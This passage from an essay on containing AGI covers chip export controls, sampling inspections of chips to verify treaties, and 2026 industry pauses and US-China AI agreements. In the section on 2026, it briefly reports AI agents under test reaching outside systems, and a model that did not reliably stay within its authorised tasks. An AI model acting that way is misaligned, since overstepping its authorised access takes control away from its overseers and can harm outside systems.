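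But pressure to relax the rules would build. If a country let AGI do only half of what it could, the gain from changing its laws would grow each year, and its voters could see how much richer a neighbour with looser laws had become. They might still prefer slower growth if the neighbour's wages had collapsed.

### Controlling the chips

Hardware offers the best chance of containment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A handful of governments could therefore decide who gets a large AGI workforce, even if the software leaked. The 100 million AGIs in Cunningham's example would draw about 70 gigawatts, the output of some 70 large nuclear reactors, and nobody could hide data centres that large. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this dependence on hardware makes regulation more plausible than it seemed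 a decade earlier.

The United States restricts chip exports to China, but Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting chips abroad. A new rule to prevent this took effect on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also cover chips a data centre has already installed, if it later begins renting them to such companies. Exporters must keep records of how the data centres check their customers, including who ultimately owns those customers. Separately, shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for US-based companies.

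The rule's threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each AGI ran on one chip, a data centre could rent 750 AGI workers to a Chinese company without triggering the rule. That many workers wouldn't noticeably change the Chinese economy, but they might be enough for a serious cyberattack. Chip controls are therefore much better suited to limiting growth abroad than to preventing harm.

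They also do nothing to slow AGI in the United States, and the same rule loosened control over software by removing an export restriction on the weights of advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). That restriction was part of a Biden-era rule that the government had never enforced.

Even the chip controls may be temporary. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that President Trump suggested the government might let Nvidia sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer models have overtaken them. At past rates of improvement, chips that old give about half as much computing power per dollar as new ones. Better algorithms could make up for that within 9 to 16 months. China also has strong reasons to build its own chip industry, and the controls make that more urgent.

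A treaty between rivals would need a way to check that each side was keeping its promises. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should save occasional snapshots of the models they train, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. If a country had a million AI chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who checked 300 of the million at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

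Chip inspections work only if inspectors know where all the chips are. They would also become harder as better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for training. If a forbidden training run needed only 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance of detecting it. Verification therefore seems feasible for the first AGIs, which will probably need huge amounts of computing power, but much less feasible for copies made ten years later with far less.

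### What companies and governments did in 2026

AI companies showed in 2026 that they can stop work on their own, but only briefly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. The company paused again in September, for 11 days according to *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (Asianet Newsable). The pauses followed incidents in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing or training reached outside systems. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

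A company gives up more by shelving a finished model than by pausing briefly, so shelving one is better evidence of restraint. OpenAI's eleven-day pause was only about a tenth as long as the four months by which closed models lead open ones. OpenAI resumed training once it had tightened its security, which suggests that it was fixing particular faults rather than giving up part of its lead. No one yet knows whether a company would stop for a year while its competitors carried on.

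Anthropic's policy suggests that a company would not stop while its competitors continued. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This fits the payoff table, in which a company that stops alone loses the gain but still bears the risk that others create.

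In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the AI industry to slow down together. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Unlike admitting evaluators, coordinating the pace requires rival companies to agree.

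At the end of that month, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit. It does not restrict what the companies build or sell.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold regular meetings on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, later said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

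Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new chip controls took effect on the day of the meeting, and HeadTopics reports that China had already threatened countermeasures.

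None of these agreements requires either country to give up any growth, which is probably why they were possible. They could still make containment more likely later. In the payoff table, both countries hold back voluntarily once they expect each deployment to harm them more than it benefits them. Governments that warn each other about accidents and compare test results could at least estimate that harm better.
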